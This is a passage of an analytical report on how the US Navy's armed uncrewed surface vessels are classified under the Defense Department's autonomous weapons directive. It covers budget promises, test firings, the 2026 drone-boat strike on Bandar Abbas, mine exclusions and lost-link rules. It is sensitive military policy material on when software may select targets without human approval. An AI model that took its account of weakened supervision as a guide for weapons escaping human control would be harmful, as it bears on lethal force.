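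The same budget passage allowed missions with operators on the loop. This is not a contradiction if the loop terms describe how the ship is run. An operator could let the vessel cross an ocean by itself and attend to it only when prompted, but would still have to act before it could fire. The Navy would describe that vessel as "on the loop," and it would be semi-autonomous under the directive as long as the operator selected the targets.

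### The successor vessels

The program that the promise applied to did not last. The Navy's request for research and development funding for the large vessel fell from $117.4 million for fiscal year 2024 to $54.0 million for fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2025, shortly before becoming the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle told senators in writing that the vessel had been "mission-restricted and unaffordable", as quoted by The Cipher Brief. His complaint was about cost and flexibility, and nothing in it suggests that the Navy gave up on the vessel because it found human control of the missiles too restrictive.

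The replacement was the Modular Attack Surface Craft. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reprints the Navy's July 2025 request to industry. Operators would control the craft from "an off-hull operating station", either ashore or on another vessel, which kept one element of the 2023 promise. The Navy expected the craft to take on anti-ship and strike missions, but it did not ask that the craft be unable to fire without operators.

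Two of the Navy's requests could make close human control harder. It wanted a craft that could "safely continue the mission if communications with the control station are lost", and a control station that could run several craft at once. The first request is probably about navigation, because it appears under the heading of autonomous maneuver, next to requirements about avoiding collisions. But the Navy did not define "the mission", and for a missile carrier the mission could include an attack.

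The Navy's budget for fiscal year 2026 is weaker evidence. The passages that the Congressional Research Service quotes also lack the promise, but they have several cuts and focus on surveillance and information operations as the craft's first missions. The Navy may have kept the promise in a passage they omit.

Less than a year later, the Navy changed its plans again. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April that the Navy had cancelled the Modular Attack Surface Craft competition in favor of a "Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Family of Systems". Rebecca Gassler manages the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque sets the requirements for surface ships. The new vessels are to carry sensors, communications relays, supplies or weapons in shipping containers. Crewed ships will "assure command and control"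 of them in the hardest combat conditions. The written statement does not cover who will release the weapons.

In the opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Trinque said that combining crewed and uncrewed ships would provide "local autonomy without sacrificing the accountability or clear direction" of command at sea. This is reassuring about command, but it leaves open who would decide to fire, because a captain can give clear direction and remain accountable while a vessel selects its own targets.

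Containers complicate any new commitment. Trinque told the senators that they allow "relatively modest requirements" for the vessels and possibly much more demanding ones for the systems inside the containers. In 2023 the Navy could make its commitment about the ship because the missiles and combat system were to be part of it. If a container has its own launcher and targeting software, limits on the vessel may not cover those systems, so the Navy would need to apply the rule to both the vessel and the container.

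The Navy has also been less clear about who the operator will be. Gassler and Trinque wrote that the Navy was exploring having contractors operate the vessels and, in some cases, own them. Trinque also told the subcommittee that uncrewed vessels "require trained professional sailors". These statements could both be true if contractors run only unarmed vessels or handle only navigation, but the written testimony includes neither limit. The 2023 promise and the directive's definition of an operator would not settle the question, because the promise refers to a "human operator" and the definition to "a person".

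The Navy has never publicly withdrawn its promise that a human would release the weapons, but that promise lapsed along with the vessel it described, and the statements that replaced it are weaker. The defense official who told NOTUS about keeping a human in the loop was speaking of the whole department, and that assurance is too general to replace the Navy's promise.

Meanwhile, the Navy is buying and deploying uncrewed vessels. In July 2026, a small reconnaissance boat took part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). The Navy ordered 30 medium vessels in September (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). In October, it sent an uncrewed vessel to sea to support a carrier strike group for the first time (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys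 unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*).

### How much the statements count

The 2023 budget is the strongest evidence of the Navy's intentions because it describes a particular vessel and its equipment, which engineers could later check. The Framework and the 2026 testimony are much weaker evidence because they set out general aims for many kinds of system, and a vessel in either category could satisfy them.

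None of the statements is a binding rule on the use of weapons. A budget justification explains a request for money, and the Navy writes a new one every year. A request to industry binds a shipbuilder only if its terms are written into a contract. If the Navy had broken the 2023 promise by giving the large vessel an autonomous firing mode, it would have had to answer to Congress. But it would not have violated the directive as long as the mode passed senior review or qualified for an exemption.

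The Navy chose to promise that its large vessel would not fire without a deliberate human action. The directive does not require this of every armed vessel, and a later program could lawfully do without it.

The software that the Navy installs, the procedures it teaches crews and the record a program must keep of why its weapon is exempt from senior review would be better evidence of a vessel's category, and of what the Navy intends, than a sentence in an old budget.

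## How different armed vessels would be classified

American uncrewed vessels have fired missiles in several tests and exercises, and in July 2026 three explosive boats struck an Iranian naval base. No official account of these events places a vessel in one of the directive's categories, so the classifications below are inferences from the directive's wording and from what the military has disclosed about each event. The wording is explicit that a type of ship is not a specific target group and that the directive does not apply to mines.

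### A missile vessel under a crewed ship's control

In the simplest arrangement, an officer on a destroyer chooses a target for an uncrewed vessel some distance away. The vessel steers itself into position, receives the target data and launches a missile on command. It is a semi-autonomous weapon system because its software plays no part in choosing the target.

The test ship Ranger is the best-known example of an armed uncrewed surface vessel. On September 3, 2021, the Pentagon released a video of "an SM-6 launched from a modular launcher off of USV Ranger" (The Maritime Executive, *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel*, 2021). The launch probably took place in late 2020, according to Scott's *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*. Ranger, a 59-meter converted supply ship, fired one missile from a four-cell launcher in a container on its aft deck, using targeting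 data from a third party.

The Pentagon released no further details, so the target, the person who ordered the launch and that person's location are unknown. "Third party" means only that the data came from somewhere other than Ranger. TWZ's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an SM-6 Missile* described how such ships might launch remotely on cues from warships, fighter aircraft or satellites. Any of these could send data to an officer who picks the target or to software that picks it. The case for calling the Ranger launch semi-autonomous is therefore based on the Navy's 2023 promise about the large missile vessels that were to follow, not on any account of the launch.

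The U.S. Navy (2021) reported that the destroyer USS John Finn fired a missile on April 25, 2021, at a target that crewed and uncrewed systems had tracked together. The destroyer had a crew, so the launch is not an example of an armed uncrewed vessel.

More recently, a Saildrone Surveyor, an uncrewed vessel with a sail, launched two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles off Hawaii, according to a company press release in Seapower Magazine, *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV* (2026). The launch took place during RIMPAC 2026, a multinational naval exercise held that summer. The Surveyor is 65 feet long, so a vessel smaller than a corvette can carry guided missiles. *Sail-powered drone fires guided missiles in US Navy live-fire test* (Szondy, 2026) reported that sensor feeds from a carrier strike group guided the missiles. As with Ranger, the source of the sensor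 data does not establish who selected the target.

The arrangement would become autonomous, with no change aboard the uncrewed vessel, if the Navy connected the launchers to a destroyer's combat system and the destroyer's crew switched on an automatic mode in which software selects targets and orders launches.

### A small boat with a remotely fired gun or missiles

A small armed boat often carries both the sensors that find a target and the weapon that attacks it. The boat can therefore carry out more of an attack itself, and only the operator's decision about which targets to engage keeps it in the semi-autonomous category.

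Navy engineers in Virginia built an early armed uncrewed surface vessel, the Expeditionary Warfare craft, and showed it to senior officials at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, on July 18, 2019. Naval Surface Warfare Center Dahlgren Division's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019) describes a 40-foot self-driving boat with a .50-caliber machine gun and a launcher for Hellfire missiles. The boat used radar and video to find and track contacts. Its weapons used video and infrared systems to identify targets automatically, alert the operator and aim. During the demonstration, the craft located potential threats by itself, and its operators decided whether to engage them. The article mentions no live shots.

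Bob Gripshover, who managed the project, said the machine looks for threats and a person chooses whether and when to attack them. This closely matches the directive's semi-autonomous category. The center's technical director, John Fiore, praised the same craft for its "autonomous sensing, targeting, and engagement systems", which sounds more like an autonomous weapon. Gripshover's description is better evidence because it specifies how tasks were split between the machine and a person.

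On October 23, 2023, the Navy fired live weapons in the Middle East from a T38 Devil Ray, a small boat made by MARTAC. The boat carried a launcher for small missiles called the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System. It scored direct hits on a target boat in several firings, according to *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023) by NAVCENT, the Navy command for the region. A human operator ashore "made the engagement decisions".

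The command repeated the exercise on November 27, 2023, in the central Arabian Gulf. The crewed warship USS Indianapolis served as the command center, and a network linking it with three uncrewed boats and an uncrewed aircraft passed targeting data to every station. Vernier (2023) reported in *Littoral Combat Ship, Unmanned Systems Pair Up to Advance Lethality* that, as before, a Devil Ray hit the target boat each time and the operator ashore decided when to engage.

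These two exercises are the clearest cases on record because the Navy stated who made the decision. It did not use the word "semi-autonomous" or refer to the directive, but a person who decides to engage a particular boat has also selected it, at least when there is only one target boat in the exercise. The network does not change this, because one operator made the decision even though targeting data reached many stations.

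The directive is better read as covering a boat armed only with a machine gun if software identifies targets and aims the gun. The Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes "unguided munitions," which could be read to exempt the boat because bullets are unguided. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and this system includes the gun and its software, so the exclusion seems to cover only the bullets. Under the broader reading, even a gun that selected and fired on boats autonomously would be exempt.

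The Expeditionary Warfare craft would become an autonomous weapon system, rather than a semi-autonomous one, if its software could fire on a contact without waiting for the operator to respond to the alert. That might take a small software change, since the craft could already search, track, identify and aim. The craft would still be autonomous if the operator had a few seconds to cancel each shot, because the software would have picked the target.

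### A missile that looks for one ship in a group

An uncrewed vessel may also fire a missile that must distinguish its assigned target from other ships in the same formation. For example, an officer might select the largest of four enemy warships. Near the end of the flight, the missile's seeker detects all four. Its software compares them with a description of the assigned ship and steers the missile toward the best match.

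No American uncrewed vessel is publicly known to have made such an attack. The SM-6 that Ranger fired has its own radar seeker and can be used against ships, so the hardware is close to what such an attack would need. Sinking exercises are a poor test, however, because a missile is unlikely to have to select between ships. The Navy holds these exercises only after surveying the area for people and other vessels, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *U.S. and Partner Nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026).

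In this configuration, the vessel and missile are probably semi-autonomous. The definition's basic test is whether the weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and a missile that searches for one assigned ship and does not attack the others meets that test. The configuration does not fit well under the directive's rule for homing missiles, which relies on procedures to keep unselected targets out of the seeker's search area. No procedure can do that when the selected ship is sailing in formation with three others. But that rule is only one example in the definition, which also allows software to guide a weapon onto a selected target.

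The officer could avoid the difficulty by selecting all four ships as a specific target group. Every ship in the seeker's view would then be a selected target.

Whether the officer selects one ship or all four also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the missile's software fails to recognize the largest ship and the missile hits an escort instead. That hit is an unintended engagement if the officer selected only the largest ship, even though the escort is an enemy warship, but not if the officer selected the whole flotilla. Commanders therefore have a reason to select a group when they would accept a hit on any ship in it, and a reason not to when one of the ships might be a hospital ship.

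The weapon would instead be autonomous if the missile were allowed to attack a substitute that the officer had not selected. For example, if the missile were instructed to find the assigned ship or else hit any other warship nearby, software would choose the second target.

### An explosive boat sent against one designated vessel

An explosive boat is both the vessel and the munition, since it runs into its target and explodes. An interceptor boat works the same way when an operator sends it to ram or blow up a particular craft. Either is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target and the boat's software only navigates, tracks and homes in.

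American forces used such boats in combat on July 12, 2026. Three Corsairs "hit the port at Bandar Abbas Naval Base", according to *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East. CENTCOM's separate release on that night's strikes (2026) listed "one-way attack sea drones" among the weapons. Neither statement covers who steered the boats, who chose the point of impact or how much their software did.

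The Corsair is a 24-foot boat made by the Texas company Saronic. It can carry 1,000 pounds for more than 1,000 nautical miles and reach 35 knots (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). The Navy had deployed Corsairs in the region since late March, and in June one of them picked up two soldiers whose helicopter had crashed. The directive covers a Corsair only when it is armed, so whether it applies to a particular boat can change between missions.

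Published descriptions of the Corsair leave open how much control human operators had during the attack. The Jerusalem Post reported that the boats can operate alone or in swarms "with a human operator in the loop via data link". Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) cites reports that the boat's software can also navigate and operate without communications or satellite positioning. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*, wrote that the official video shows the boats "independently approaching" the base. However, the 25-second clip cannot show whether an operator was steering, and "independently" may mean only that the boats approached separately.

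The boats would most likely be classified as semi-autonomous, though this is an inference from their target. A naval base does not move, so planners could choose it well before the boats left, and they had no obvious reason to leave that choice to software.

Altman (2026) observed in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* that CENTCOM named a maintenance facility as the target, while the video appears to show a boat hitting a small Ghadir-class submarine that was out of the water. This discrepancy slightly complicates the classification. If planners selected that submarine, or chose its berth as the aim point, the attack easily fits the semi-autonomous definition. If they selected only the facility and software searched it for something valuable, the software may have selected an individual target. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that this happened.

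Unlike the earlier firings, the Bandar Abbas attack was also operational use, which counts as fielding even for a prototype. An autonomous version of the Corsair would have needed senior approval or a waiver before the attack, unless an exemption covered it. CENTCOM mentioned neither in its statements, which is consistent with the Corsair being semi-autonomous but does not prove it.

The strike was the first American use of modern sea drones in combat, although CENTCOM omitted the word "modern." During the Allied landings in southern France on August 15, 1944, the U.S. Navy used radio-controlled landing craft packed with explosives to clear underwater obstacles, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Allied warships had to destroy some that malfunctioned and veered toward friendly ships. People had chosen the obstacles, so the boats would have been at most semi-autonomous by today's definitions.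 The directive still aims to reduce the risk of failures like these.

Five days after the Bandar Abbas strike, the Navy used a smaller explosive boat, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), to attack the hulk of the former assault ship USS Peleliu during a RIMPAC sinking exercise more than 50 nautical miles off Kauai. U.S. 3rd Fleet's account does not mention the drone boats, but Sarah Weinstein, who commands the unit that operated them, confirmed the GARC's role.

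Reports differ on how many boats exploded and how they were guided. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) described two "Navy-piloted" boats detonating at the waterline. TWZ's *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026) cites a source who said that two boats were present but only one attacked, "end-to-end", using a full autonomy package from Anduril. Cosentino (2026), in *USVs and missiles take center stage at RIMPAC 2026 SINKEX*, also reports that one boat struck and a second filmed. The single-boat version is more convincing because two accounts support it and it explains who took the close-up footage of the damage.

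The disagreement about piloting has little bearing on the category because the Navy had chosen the hulk before the exercise began. A boat that drove itself to the Peleliu and exploded would still be semi-autonomous if its operators had designated that ship as the target. Barrett reports that sailors can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar. Both methods start with a person choosing the target.

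American special forces used explosive boats earlier in 2026 at Balikatan, an annual exercise with the Philippines. Chase Tactical's *Green Berets Sink Ship With Explosive Drone Boat in Philippines Exercise* reported that Green Berets remotely operated the boats that helped sink the MV Manfil, a decommissioned commercial ship. Chase Tactical is an equipment seller's blog, so the remote operation is not firmly established. Defence Blog's *U.S. Special Forces sink a ship with Ukrainian-designed drone boats* (2026) reported that the boats had impact fuses and resembled Ukraine's Magura drones, although the Magura's manufacturer denied authorizing them. If the soldiers steered the boats all the way to impact, the boats may fall under the exclusion for manually guided munitions. Otherwise they were semi-autonomous, and in either case they would not require senior review.

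Other American drone boats have served in the war with Iran, but none is confirmed to have carried out an attack. The Jerusalem Post reported that a GARC had logged more than 450 hours on patrols. In September, sea-level footage of the burning tanker Kylo suggested that an American drone boat was close by, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters*. The boat was probably filming, but the footage doesn't show that it hit the tanker.

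An armed vessel is harder to keep within the semi-autonomous category when its target is moving. Suppose an operator sends an interceptor after one speedboat, and the speedboat passes close to a fishing vessel. If the interceptor hits the fishing vessel because its radar confused the two, that is an unintended engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon. If its designers meant it to pick another target whenever it lost the one the operator chose, it was an autonomous weapon from the start.

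### The same boat told to attack any vessel of a given type

Suppose the operator orders the explosive boat to attack any missile boat within a certain stretch of water, without designating a particular vessel. The explosive boat goes there, searches with its radar and cameras, compares each contact with its stored descriptions of missile boats, and runs into the first one that matches. The operator has chosen the type of target, the area and perhaps a time limit, but the software has chosen which vessel to attack.

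This vessel is an autonomous weapon system, and this is the most certain of the six classifications. The officer's order names a type of vessel, which is not a specific target group, so it does not select a target in the directive's sense, however small the area or well tested the software. The vessel would still be an autonomous weapon system if an operator could call off the attack.

There is no public evidence that an American vessel has attacked in this way, though some of the necessary abilities may exist. Inside Unmanned Systems notes reports that Corsairs can coordinate attacks, patrols and searches. Coordinated attacks fit the semi-autonomous category if operators have selected every target, because the boats only divide the targets among themselves. Searches also fit if the boats report what they find and wait for an operator's decision. The boats become autonomous weapons when they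 can search and then attack what they find without an operator's approval.

Either of two changes would move the boat back into the semi-autonomous category. The boat could stop before attacking and send a picture to an operator, who would select or reject the contact. This requires a working radio link at the moment of attack. Alternatively, the officer could name a particular flotilla that other sensors were tracking, instead of a type of vessel, which requires good intelligence beforehand.

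A vessel's classification can change if its targeting modes change. A Corsair or GARC that can attack only a designated vessel is semi-autonomous. If the Navy adds a mode for attacking any vessel of a given type, the craft becomes autonomous under the rule for weapons with two modes.

### A vessel that lays mines

A naval mine waits in the water and explodes, or releases a weapon, when its sensors detect a suitable ship, without a person selecting that ship. Many mines would therefore meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes mines without giving a reason or defining "mine".

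The exclusion matters most for mines that operate largely on their own. The Navy's planned Hammerhead would be tethered to the seabed and hold an antisubmarine torpedo, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would have to detect a submarine and release the torpedo with no operator involved. As of 2023, the Navy wanted a large uncrewed submarine to lay the Hammerhead covertly. An uncrewed surface vessel could also lay mines.

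The directive probably doesn't classify an uncrewed vessel whose only weapons are mines. The vessel carries the mines to a place that an officer has chosen, releases them and leaves. It neither selects nor engages a ship, and the directive excludes the mines that do. Even if the vessel's software chose the exact spot for each mine, choosing a location is different from identifying a target. Adding a missile launcher would bring the vessel under the directive, and its category would then depend on how the missiles' targets were selected.

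An explosive boat could act much like a mine by drifting outside an enemy harbor for days with its engine off, then starting up and ramming a warship when it came out. If the boat counted as a mine, it would be exempt from the directive's rules on design, testing and senior review, although the law of war would still apply.

The boat could reasonably be called a mine because it waits for a ship and attacks without an operator. Its ability to move toward the target does not settle the question, since the Hammerhead mine's torpedo also moves. The directive does not define "mine", so its text does not exclude the boat.

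The argument against classifying an explosive boat as a mine is stronger. A mine is ordinarily a device laid in the water and left there, while an explosive boat can patrol, change position, chase a ship for hundreds of miles or return to port. The directive also covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and many of those can wait for a target. If waiting were enough to make a weapon a mine, the exclusion would cover loitering munitions in general and leave much of the directive without effect. The label would also be awkward for the Navy, because the law of naval warfare separately restricts mines, including free-floating ones.

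The hardest case to classify is a boat moored to the seabed that casts off only when a target comes near. It would work much like a Hammerhead on the surface, so it is hard to explain why one should be a mine and the other an autonomous weapon. If the boat could not leave its mooring and exploded when a ship touched it, calling it a mine would be reasonable. A revised directive could settle the matter by defining "mine", for example by limiting the term to devices that stay where they were laid until a target sets them off.

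### The six configurations compared

| Configuration | Who selects the target | What the machine does | Category | Change that would alter it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile vessel under a crewed ship's control | An officer on the crewed ship | Moves into position and launches | Semi-autonomous | The ship's software selects targets and orders launches | Inference; the Pentagon has not disclosed who fired Ranger's missile |
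| Small boat with a remotely fired gun or missiles | An operator ashore or on a ship | Finds, tracks and identifies contacts, then aims | Semi-autonomous | The boat fires without waiting for the operator | Inference; the Navy confirmed that an operator made the 2023 decisions |
| Missile that looks for one ship in a group | An officer, before launch | Recognizes the assigned ship and homes in | Probably semi-autonomous | The missile may attack a substitute that nobody selected | Inference; no known American firing from an uncrewed vessel |
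| Explosive boat sent against one designated vessel | An operator, before or during the run | Navigates, follows the target and explodes | Semi-autonomous, or excluded if an operator steers to impact | The boat may pick another target if it loses the first | Inference; CENTCOM has not disclosed who controlled the Corsairs |
| Explosive boat told to attack any vessel of a type | The boat's software | Searches, chooses a vessel and attacks | Autonomous | An operator picks the vessel or names a particular flotilla | Inference, closely based on the directive's definition of a target group |
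| Vessel that lays mines | The mine's sensors, after laying | Carries and releases the mines | Probably none | The vessel also carries missiles, or the "mine" is a boat that can hunt | The exclusion of mines is official; its effect on the vessel is an inference |

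## What a vessel may do when it loses contact with its operators

An uncrewed vessel depends on radio or satellite links to reach the people who select its targets, and in a war the enemy would try to jam those links. If contact fails, a semi-autonomous vessel may still attack a target that an operator has already selected, but it may not pick a new one. The 2012 directive included this rule explicitly, and although the 2023 directive omits it, most of the rule follows from the newer directive's other provisions.

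### The 2012 rule

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 version of the directive let the armed forces use semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, without senior review. For those "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms", designers had to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons could attack only individual targets or specific groups that an authorized human operator had already selected.

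The condition applied only to uncrewed platforms, presumably because a crewed ship still has people aboard to make decisions when its radio fails. It covered degraded links as well as lost ones, so it would have applied to a vessel whose operator saw only a delayed or broken picture. It did not require the vessel to stop, return to port or hold its fire.

Just Security writes that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection, which the condition would have allowed. It also describes Russia's V2U, another loitering munition, which can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control. An American vessel designed to do the same whenever its link failed would not have met the condition.

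Semi-autonomous weapons normally did not need senior review. Under paragraph 4.d, one without the lost-link safeguard could still be approved, but it had to go through that review.

### What the 2023 text kept

The 2023 text omits the condition. It also limits senior review to autonomous weapons, so a purely semi-autonomous weapon's behavior without a link no longer makes that review necessary. Several other provisions still apply to a vessel that has lost contact with its operators.

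The most important provision is the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which has no exception for a lost link. If the Navy intends a vessel to choose its own targets after losing contact, the vessel has an autonomous mode. The two-mode rule then requires senior review unless an exemption applies.

The directive's limits on the time, area and other conditions of an engagement still apply. A weapon that cannot stay within them must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. A vessel with no link cannot obtain input, so it must end the engagement. This is stricter than the 2012 wording, which limited only the time and used "seek" instead of "obtain". Under that wording, a vessel that asked for instructions and got no answer could arguably have continued.

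A vessel that loses contact may continue to attack the target it was given, as long as it is still within its limits. Commanders could make a working link one of the constraints on an engagement, so that losing the link would end the engagement, but the directive does not require them to.

Both versions of the glossary list "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and the armed forces must design weapons to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. This duty is less definite than the 2012 condition. A failure is a loss of *intended* functionality, so a vessel built to keep attacking without contact may be working as designed. The 2023 text adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, whereas the 2012 condition made no allowance for the mission.

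The 2023 text also requires tests against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Those tests should include jamming if the vessel receives its orders by radio.

### Whether the rule survived

There is a good case that the rule survives by implication. The 2012 condition largely repeated the definition, since a weapon intended to engage only selected targets should not engage other ships, even if it loses its link. The drafters may have considered the condition redundant once they added the two-mode rule. This would fit Horowitz's description of the changes as minor. Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) similarly concludes that the update clarified the policy without changing much of its substance.

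One can argue that the department loosened the rule, because the 2012 condition governed how engineers built a weapon, while the 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use it. If an oversight caused a vessel's software to keep searching for targets and attacking them after the link dropped, the vessel could still count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review, because nobody intended it to operate that way. Under the 2012 text, the same vessel would have lacked a required safeguard.

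The department also had a motive to loosen the rule. Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He gave this as a reason for updating the directive in general and did not connect it to the deleted sentence. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new version seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

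The department does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly, and Scharre did not comment on it. According to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed Pentagon official explained several other changes at a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023. The official attributed the switch from "shall" to "will" to the department's style guide, and said that the drafters had removed a reference to "control" for technical accuracy. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that every change responded to at least one question about the original directive. If so, someone had presumably asked about the lost-link condition, but the question is not public.

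Most of the rule survived. A planned switch to autonomous targeting needs senior review under both the earlier text and the 2023 text, unless an exemption applies. But the 2023 text no longer includes an express duty to guard against an *unplanned* switch, or the senior review that backed up that duty. The general requirements for testing and reliability fill part of the gap, but they leave more room to decide how much risk is acceptable. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could fill the rest by restoring one sentence.

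### One attack, step by step

Suppose an operator on a destroyer controls an uncrewed vessel that carries four missiles and is meant to be semi-autonomous. The table shows one attack under each text.

| Time | Event | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The operator selects an enemy frigate | Allowed | Allowed |
| 09:05 | The vessel launches a missile at the frigate | Allowed | Allowed |
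| 09:08 | The operator loses contact with the vessel and the missile | The missile may continue, because an operator had already selected its target | The missile may continue within its limits of time and area |
| 09:15 | The missile's seeker switches on and detects the frigate and a second ship | The missile may attack only the frigate. A design that let it attack the second ship instead would need senior review | The missile may attack only the frigate. If the Navy intends it to accept a substitute, it is autonomous and needs senior review unless exempt |
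| 09:20 | The vessel's own radar detects the second ship | The vessel may track the ship but not fire, and its designers must have built in that restraint | The vessel may track the ship but not fire, though no rule expressly requires a built-in restraint |
| 09:50 | The link returns | The operator may select the second ship | The operator may select the second ship |

If the missile hits the second ship at 09:15 by mistake, the hit is an unintended engagement under both texts, whether or not the vessel has a link to its operators.

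The case is harder if the link fails at 09:02, after the operator has selected the frigate but before the vessel has fired. Both texts allow software to control when a vessel fires at a selected target, so the vessel could launch its missile while out of contact with its operators. The Navy's 2023 promise about its large missile vessel was probably stricter, because it required a deliberate action by a remote operator before any engagement, but an attack order sent at 09:00 might have counted as that action.

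Waiting makes such a launch riskier. By the afternoon the frigate might have surrendered, or the two sides might have agreed to a ceasefire, and the vessel would not have received the news. The main protection is the time limit on the engagement, which works only if commanders keep it short.

### Whether supervision survives a broken link

The exemption for autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vessels covers only operator-supervised weapons, which their operators can stop. A weapon probably no longer qualifies when its operators lose contact with it.

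The 2023 glossary defines a supervised system as one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. The Navy could argue that a vessel with a working override remains supervised during an outage, because the definition concerns design and the link will probably come back.

The rest of the definition undercuts this argument. Operators must be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the same glossary lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. If the override works only by radio, operators lose it in one of the situations the definition is meant to cover. The better reading is that a weapon designed to keep choosing targets while nobody can reach it is not operator-supervised, because otherwise a vessel could choose targets for days without contact and still count as supervised.

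The 2012 directive defined supervision almost identically, but the problem seldom arose because its exemption for supervised weapons covered only the defense of crewed platforms and installations. Scharre points out that people stationed with a weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. On an uncrewed vessel, the communications link may be the only way to stop the weapon.

The Navy could preserve supervision by designing the vessel to check regularly for a signal from its control station and lock its weapons if the signal stops. Apart from shots already in the air, no engagement could then continue without operators being able to stop it. However, an enemy could disarm the vessel by jamming the signal.

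Designers would also have to decide how long the vessel should wait after losing contact before it locks its weapons. A ten-second loss of contact hardly matters while a vessel is crossing an ocean, but it could last longer than an engagement against an incoming missile. The definition doesn't specify a time limit, but operators must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, so the acceptable wait depends on how much damage the weapon could do in that time.

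A vessel that keeps selecting targets and firing after it loses its link can still comply with the directive, but it counts as an unsupervised autonomous weapon. It would need senior review unless it used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a radar, because that exemption does not require supervision. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target where communications are blocked and cannot be overruled after launch. In his view, the commander who authorizes its use and the operator who launches it provide the human judgment that the directive requires. His example supports the use of weapons that operators cannot recall, but those weapons would still count as unsupervised.

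### How reliable the links have been

The public evidence on the Navy's links to its uncrewed vessels consists of a few incidents, mostly involving Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage cut off two dozen uncrewed vessels during a Navy test off California and halted operations for almost an hour. No enemy was involved, and the outage also affected millions of other Starlink users. A Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026), which drew on internal Navy documents, described it as one of several such disruptions to Navy tests.

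The Defense Post's *Starlink Glitch Leaves US Navy Drone Boats Drifting* reports another disruption under heavy data traffic during exercises in April 2025. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes the finding that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". This sounds more like a degraded link than a lost one. The limitation is a particular concern because the Navy has asked for control stations that can run several craft at once.

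These incidents show that one fault can cut off many vessels at the same time, and for much longer than an engagement lasts. If those vessels had carried autonomous weapons that kept working without contact, the operators would have been unable to stop any of them during the outage. A second link that did not depend on Starlink would reduce this risk. The incidents do not show how often links fail, because the number of trouble-free hours is not public.

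A long outage also makes an earlier target selection less useful. After an hour, the target may be so far away that the vessel has to search for it again. As when a flotilla scatters, the vessel then risks picking out a ship that is the same type as the target but is not the one selected.

The boats off California drifted until contact returned. Drifting is safe in a test, but it would make a vessel an easy target in a war. In 2025 the Navy requested craft that can continue a mission without contact, and it has good reason to want them. The Navy could let these craft keep navigating and avoiding attack without letting them choose targets.

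Communications can also fail inside a vessel's control system while the radio link is working. During a Navy test in 2025, an autonomous boat made by BlackSea suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the causes included human error, software failures and a breakdown in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. A safeguard that locks the weapons only when the radio signal stops would not catch this kind of fault. The 2012 condition might have covered it, because it applied to degraded "communications" and did not limit the word to radio links.

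## When a vessel may defend itself without senior review

The 2023 directive lets the Navy put an autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel for the vessel's own defense without senior review, as long as operators can stop the weapon and it selects only equipment as targets. The 2012 version required senior review for the same weapon because its defensive exemptions covered only ships and bases with people in them. Navies have the best reason to let software fire by itself when defending a vessel, since an incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

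### Why ships automate defense

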